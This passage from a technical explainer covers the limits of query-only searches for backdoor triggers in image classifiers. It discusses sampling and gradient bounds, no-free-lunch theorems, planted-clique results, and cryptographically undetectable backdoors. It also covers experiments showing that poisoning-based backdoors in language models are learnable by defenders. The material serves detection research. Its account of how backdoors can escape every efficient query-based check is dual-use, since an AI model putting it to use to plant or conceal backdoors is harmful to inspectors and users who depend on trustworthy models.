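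chance of failure ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L·exp(−2rη²)

where the second term is Hoeffding's bound multiplied by the number of patches. To keep the total below δ, Hwang and Seok allow each term half of it. Solving for L and r gives

L = ln(2/δ)/ρ and r = ln(4L/δ)/(2η²)

both rounded up. In the earlier example, with one working patch in a million and a 5% risk of failure, L is a million times ln 40, which gives the 3.7 million patches. Finding a working patch with 95% probability would take only 3.0 million draws if she could recognise it without error, and the rest of the increase comes from reserving half of the risk for misjudged patches.

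The number of images needed per patch depends mainly on the gap in ASR between good and bad patches. In the example, the gap runs from 35% to 95%, so the threshold is 65% and η is 0.3, which gives the 109 images per patch. If bad patches could have an ASR of up to 85%, η would be only 0.05, and she would need 3,901 images per patch and 14.4 billion queries in all.

Hwang and Seok assume new images for every patch, which would take about 400 million images even in the easier case. The proof does not require new images, because it only adds up the probabilities of error, which is valid even if the errors are related. The same 109 images can therefore be used for every patch. This works only if she draws the patches without looking at earlier results. If the images influence which patch comes next, as in annealing, she needs the larger bound that covers the whole family of candidates.

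In theory, random sampling is less likely to fail than annealing if the runs are long enough, whatever the values of ρ and D. Its chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of draws, while the chance that annealing ends at the wrong candidate falls no faster than a power of the number of steps. But this advantage may appear only after an impractically long run. If one patch in 10²⁰ works, sampling needs about 3 × 10²⁰ draws for a 95% chance of success.

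Short runs matter more to an inspector. If one patch in a million works, 10,000 random draws have a 1% chance of including a working patch. DeBackdoor found effective triggers in nearly all the backdoored models of the Trojan Detection Challenge with 10,000 steps per label. So either far more than one patch in a million works on those models, or the search benefits from scores that rise as a patch gets closer to working. The convergence theorems do not show which explanation is right.

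### What estimated gradients can guarantee

Methods that estimate gradients from queries also have convergence theorems. For objectives with many local optima, the standard theorems guarantee only that the search will reach a point where the gradient is small.

The argument is short. Suppose the loss f is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most M for each unit of distance. The inspector estimates the gradient from one direction of random signs, with the rate along it measured exactly, and takes a step of 1/(Md) times the estimate, where d now stands for the number of values she is searching. On average, the step lowers the loss by at least

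‖∇f‖² / (2Md)

In total, the loss can fall by no more than the difference between its starting value f₀ and its lowest possible value f*. After N steps, the average squared length of the gradient along the way is therefore at most

2Md·(f₀ − f*) / N

Nesterov and Spokoiny's *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* and Ghadimi and Lan's *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* prove bounds of this kind. With exact gradients, the factor d disappears.

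For a pattern with 3,072 values, M = 1 and a loss that can fall by 3, exact gradients need 600 steps to bring the average squared gradient down to 0.01 (a length of 0.1), while random directions need 1.84 million. With 32 images and two queries per image, the random directions take 118 million queries. Measuring the full gradient by finite differences at each of the 600 steps would take 59 million, so random directions save no queries in the worst case. They can still do better in practice if only a few of the values matter.

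Random error in the loss measurements increases the bound on the number of steps. Halving the target gradient length multiplies the bound by four when there is no error, but in Ghadimi and Lan's bound for noisy measurements, the factor approaches 16 as the target gets smaller.

A small gradient is also weak evidence of success. It can occur at a good trigger, at a poor local optimum, or on a plateau where the target label's probability is close to zero on every image and small changes to the pattern don't affect it. If the score is flat around the first random patch, that patch already satisfies the guarantee.

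Once B3D is almost certain about every pixel in its mask, its gradient with respect to the mask is small even if the mask is wrong. The slope of its average loss for one pixel contains the factor 2g(1 − g), where g is the probability that the pixel is on, so the slope is close to zero whenever g is close to 0 or 1. For example, if switching on a pixel would reduce the loss by 2.9 but the search has already lowered that pixel's probability to 0.001, the slope is only 0.006 in size.

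A gradient method can also aim for the best point overall if it adds randomness on purpose. Gelfand and Mitter, in *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, study the convergence of methods with the update

new x = x − a·(∇U(x) + ξ) + b·W

where U is the function to minimise, ξ is the error in the gradient and W is normally distributed noise that the method adds itself. Both the step size a and the noise level b shrink towards zero during the run, and b plays the part of the temperature. An inspector could use a gradient estimated from queries here, with the estimation error as ξ. Like Hajek's theorem, this is a theory of endless runs, and she would still have to choose how fast the noise should fade without knowing the barriers.

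## What kinds of trigger can a query-only search not find?

If few patches activate a model's backdoor and the score does not rise as a patch gets closer to activating it, a score-based search can do no better than trying candidates one by one. Some backdoors are even harder to find, because no efficient search can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

### A trigger that gives no partial signal

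Two invented models each assign a score to the 460,800 candidates for a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels. In the graded model, a patch in the right position scores one ninth for each correct pixel, and a patch in any other position scores 0. In the all-or-nothing model, the complete pattern in the right position scores 1, and every other candidate scores 0.

On the graded model, the inspector can test an all-white patch at each of the 900 positions. Only the right position gives a score above zero, unless the trigger is entirely black. Suppose the score there is 5/9. She flips the first pixel and the score drops to 4/9, so she flips it back. She flips the second pixel and the score rises to 6/9, so she keeps the change. After trying all nine pixels, she has the whole trigger and has tested 909 candidates.

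On the all-or-nothing model, a patch with eight correct pixels scores the same as a patch with none. Flipping a pixel changes the score only if it completes the pattern, so estimated gradients, importance splitting and annealing have nothing to guide them. A run that tests 10,000 different patches has a 2.2% chance of including the right one. Finding it by testing the candidates in any order, without repeats, takes 230,400 tests on average.

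That is still feasible for such a small family of triggers, but an inspector could find an all-or-nothing trigger among the roughly 10⁶⁸ full-colour patches of the same size only by luck.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that if one search method does better than another on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on others. The theorem covers searches that never test a candidate twice and rely only on the scores of candidates already tested. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states that any two such searches perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates.

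For example, suppose there are three patches and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible models. A search that tests two patches finds a working one in six of the eight models, whichever patches it picks. Using the first result to choose the second patch does not help, because every untested patch works in exactly half of the remaining models.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes by the same reasoning that, averaged over all problems, moving towards better scores works no better than moving towards worse ones. On that average, an inspector who always kept the worse of two patches would do just as well as one who kept the better.

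Annealing may still do better than guessing on real classifiers. In most of the possible assignments, the scores are scrambled, so moving a white square by one pixel changes the score as unpredictably as replacing it with an unrelated patch. An inspector is unlikely to meet such a classifier, because classifiers usually give similar outputs for similar images.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes exactly when the no-free-lunch theorem holds. The set of possible problems must be closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. Each problem must also be equally likely.

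The all-or-nothing model meets both conditions if each of the 460,800 patches is equally likely to be the trigger. Shuffling the scores moves the score of 1 to a different patch, which gives another all-or-nothing model. The theorem therefore applies, and no search without repeats can average fewer than 230,400 tests. Graded models do not meet the conditions, because the patches that score as having eight correct pixels are all one flip away from the trigger, and shuffling would scatter those scores. A search can use this closeness to find the trigger, which is how 909 tests can be enough.

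Few sets are closed under permutation. With three patches that either work or fail, 15 of the 255 possible sets of models are closed. With four patches, 31 of the 65,535 possible sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint also consider it unlikely that the problems people meet in practice form such a set.

The theorem does mean that an inspector needs some reason to expect her method to work on the model. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for detection. Unless the data can take only a very small number of values, no detector works against every possible attacker, so a detector has to make assumptions about the attack, stated or not. DeBackdoor's trigger templates are assumptions of this kind. Pichler and colleagues add that detection can still work in specific scenarios, as published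 methods have shown.

### A structure that the Metropolis rule misses

A search can also fail even when the problem contains plenty of information about the answer. The best-known proof of this concerns a group of n people, where a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Someone then secretly picks k people and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find these k people, who are called the planted clique.

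In 1992, Jerrum studied a search that uses the Metropolis rule and scores a clique by its size. At each step, the search picks a person at random. If that person is outside the current clique and knows everyone in it, the search adds them. If they are already in the clique, removing them lowers the score by 1, so the search does it with probability exp(−1/T). Jerrum proved that when k is smaller than about √n, from some starting points this search cannot find a large clique in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of n.

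No known efficient algorithm finds planted cliques much smaller than √n, so Jerrum's result left open whether the search failed because of the Metropolis rule or because the problem itself is hard. *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process* (Chen, Mossel and Zadik, 2022) settled the question by proving that the search also fails for much larger cliques, of size n^α for any α below 1. Above √n, simply picking the k people with the most acquaintances works.

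Suppose there are a million people and a planted clique of 10,000. Most people know about 500,000 others, give or take several hundred. Clique members know about 505,000, so the 10,000 best-connected people are almost certainly the clique.

The Metropolis search never counts acquaintances. It starts with nobody, and the first person it adds has a 1% chance of belonging to the planted clique. If it adds ten people from outside the clique, only about one person in 1,024 knows all ten. That leaves some 980 candidates, and planted members are still only 1% of them. After about 20 people, hardly anyone is left to add. The search would begin to favour planted members only if it already held several of them. Each one roughly halves the number of outsiders it can still add but rules out no other planted members, so it would need about seven before planted members made up most of the candidates.

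The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't give a number of steps for this example. Jerrum proved only that bad starting points exist. Chen and colleagues proved that the obvious choice, starting with nobody, is a bad one for a wide range of temperatures. They also proved that simulated tempering, in which the temperature can rise as well as fall during the search, fails from some starting points. Jerrum had also asked about simulated annealing, and their result on tempering is only a step towards an answer.

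*Finding planted cliques using gradient descent* (Gheissari, Jagannath and Xu, 2023) shows that a different version of the search can recover planted cliques of about √n people or more. This version allows any group of people as a candidate, with a penalty for pairs who do not know each other, and starts with everyone. It still fails if it starts with nobody, so both the set of allowed candidates and the starting point matter.

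These theorems show that the failure of one kind of local search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. None of them concerns image classifiers, and they do not show that annealing fails to find any particular trigger. An inspector whose search finds no trigger could try another starting point, such as a large patch that the search gradually shrinks, or allow candidates that her first search excluded.

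### The fewest queries that could be enough

Hwang and Seok report how many queries the best possible search needs for the two families of 24 known models introduced earlier. It needs 4 queries in one family and 7 in the other, even though every candidate trigger has the same attack success rate (ASR) in both families.

Each model has its own working trigger, so finding the trigger is equivalent to identifying the model. Each family has 16 core models, numbered 0 to 15, which account for the difference. The eight patterns that work on the other eight models also produce wrong labels on the core models, and the inspector can use those labels as clues.

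In the fast family, these wrong labels encode the model's number in binary. A core model labels the first pattern 1 if its number is even and 2 if it is odd, and its labels for the next three patterns give the other binary digits in the same way. Model 11, for example, is 1011 in binary, so its labels for the four patterns are 2, 2, 1 and 2, with the digits read from right to left. Four queries are enough to identify any core model, and three are too few, because each query has only two possible answers on the core models and three could distinguish at most eight of them.

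In the slow family, the same patterns return each label equally often but divide the models less usefully. The first pattern gives label 1 for model 0 and models 9 to 15, and label 2 for models 1 to 8. If the inspector sees label 2, the second pattern can narrow the possibilities to models 2 to 7. After that, each query rules out only one model in the worst case, so she needs five more, or seven in total. No strategy can guarantee fewer, because every available query separates at most one of models 0 to 7 from the other seven.

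If she learns only whether the target label appeared, each query tests a single model, which is why both families then need up to 23 queries. The gap widens as the number of possible models H grows. The fast family needs log₂(2H/3) queries and the slow one H/3 − 1:

| Possible models | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, target label or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
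| 1,536 | 10 | 511 | 1,535 |
| 3,145,728 | 21 | 1,048,575 | 3,145,727 |

These minimums hold even for an inspector with unlimited computing power, because they count only queries. Accepting some risk of failure does not help much. With 3,145,728 models and a 50% chance of failure, the fast family still needs at least 20 queries and the slow one at least 524,287. The difference also remains when several triggers work. With two working triggers per model, the inspector doesn't have to identify the model exactly, and the numbers for 24 models become 3, 4 and 11.

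Hwang and Seok checked that real networks can behave this way. Their candidate triggers were patterns of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 images, with eight of the 16 pixels switched on. For each possible model, they trained one classifier for the fast family and one for the slow. They started each classifier from the same clean network and taught it the prescribed label for every pattern. With 24 models, all 576 responses in each family matched the prescribed labels. On each classifier, only the intended trigger reached an ASR of 90%, and clean accuracy stayed above 94.5%.

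The setting is highly artificial, since the inspector knows every possible model in advance and every query uses the same source image. The result shows that the success rates of all possible triggers do not by themselves determine how hard a backdoor is to find, but it does not give a minimum number of queries for an ordinary suspicious classifier.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can detect

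Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can give the model produced by any training procedure a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries. The attacker keeps a secret key, which lets her choose the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

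The theorem compares models from the honest training procedure with models from the attacker's. Let A be any algorithm that queries a model and then either raises an alarm or doesn't. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every A that runs in polynomial time,

|P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model)| ≤ a negligible amount

Here n is the security parameter, which the attacker chooses, much like the length of an encryption key. A's running time may grow as any fixed power of n. A negligible amount is one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed inverse power of n.

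This rules out every efficient query-only search. The backdoored model's answers differ from the original's only on inputs that carry the attacker's secret change, and without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one such input, except with negligible probability. Each query therefore returns what the clean model would have returned, and anything the inspector calculates from the answers, such as cASR or an estimated gradient, is also the same. Better trigger templates or slower cooling cannot help, because the search has no difference to follow.

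The search may still find a pattern that forces a label, but that pattern is a natural trigger that works equally well on the clean model. For these backdoors, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate only by a negligible amount. A detector that flags 4% of clean models would flag 4% of the backdoored ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

Suppose each query had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of hitting a backdoored input. An inspector who had sent a billion queries per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding such an input. She could eventually succeed with unlimited time, so the guarantee covers only searches that finish in a reasonable time.

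Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many backdoored inputs does not make someone better at producing new ones. By contrast, anyone who sees an ordinary patch trigger on a stop sign can copy it onto another sign.

Someone with access to the weights might find this backdoor, since the proof does not guarantee that the attacker's changes are hidden from anyone who examines the network. But for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues construct another backdoor that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, cannot be detected even with the weights and the training data.

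They also suggest a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The buyer can add random noise to an input several times and average the model's outputs, which masks small secret changes. This needs only queries, but the buyer must know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much makes the model inaccurate.

### How far this applies to ordinary poisoned models

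A worst-case theorem shows that some undetectable backdoors exist, but it doesn't show that typical backdoors are undetectable. The attacker in the query-only theorem changes the model directly. An attacker who can only add stamped and relabelled images to the training data has much less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such poisoning would usually leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise argument. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The training procedure then has to learn from those examples which inputs carry the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If the attacker's model responds to 95% of triggered inputs and 2%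 of the others, the defender's copy will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. A trigger rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant by poisoning.

Kaneko tested this on four language models, with inputs that were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, an input counted as triggered if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, it counted as triggered if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both did no better than guessing. The attacker's models classified at least 82% of their training examples correctly, but they had memorised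 them and could not apply the rule to new inputs.

This reply only partly helps an inspector who can only query the model. The formal setting gives the defender access to the weights, although retraining on labelled examples does not require the weights. The inspector's main obstacle is the lack of examples, because she has no images that carry the trigger before the model goes into use. If the trigger is an all-or-nothing patch, one triggered image next to its clean original would reveal the whole pattern, but without such an image she may have to test hundreds of thousands of patches. Kaneko treats obtaining examples as a separate problem and does not claim to solve it.

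In another of his experiments, the trigger was a set of up to ten pieces of text, all of which had to be present. The defender started without labelled examples and used an existing inversion method, which relies on the weights, to find inputs that were likely to activate the backdoor. With one or two pieces, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed more examples, and with ten, most runs failed to learn the rule to within 5% error from 10,000 examples.

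Ordinary poisoned image classifiers rarely respond only to the exact trigger planted in them. B3D and DeBackdoor often found working patches that looked nothing like the planted ones. Hwang and Seok provide further evidence from 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers with an ordinary patch backdoor. They searched for triggers made of white pixels within a region of 8 by 8 pixels, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. The search began with 16 random candidates and then mostly changed one pixel at a time, using earlier results to predict which change would help. Testing each candidate took 96 queries. With 32,768 queries, enough for 341 candidates, the search found a trigger with an ASR of at least 90% in 87% of trials when it used only whether the target label appeared, and in 89% when it used every predicted label. With 8,192 queries, the rate was 37.5% either way, so the wrong labels, which were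 very useful in the fast family, made little difference here.

The search may have succeeded mainly because many candidates work. The 16 random candidates already included a working one in about 11% of trials. If each random candidate has the same chance of working on every model, that chance is about 0.7%, and 341 random draws would include a working one 91% of the time. The chance probably varies between models, which would make random drawing less successful, but the experiment doesn't show that following the scores helped. Hwang and Seok developed the search on the models they tested it on, so its success rates may be lower on new ones. Attackers have trained some backdoors to resist inversion, and on two such kinds the same search succeeded in at most 8% of trials.
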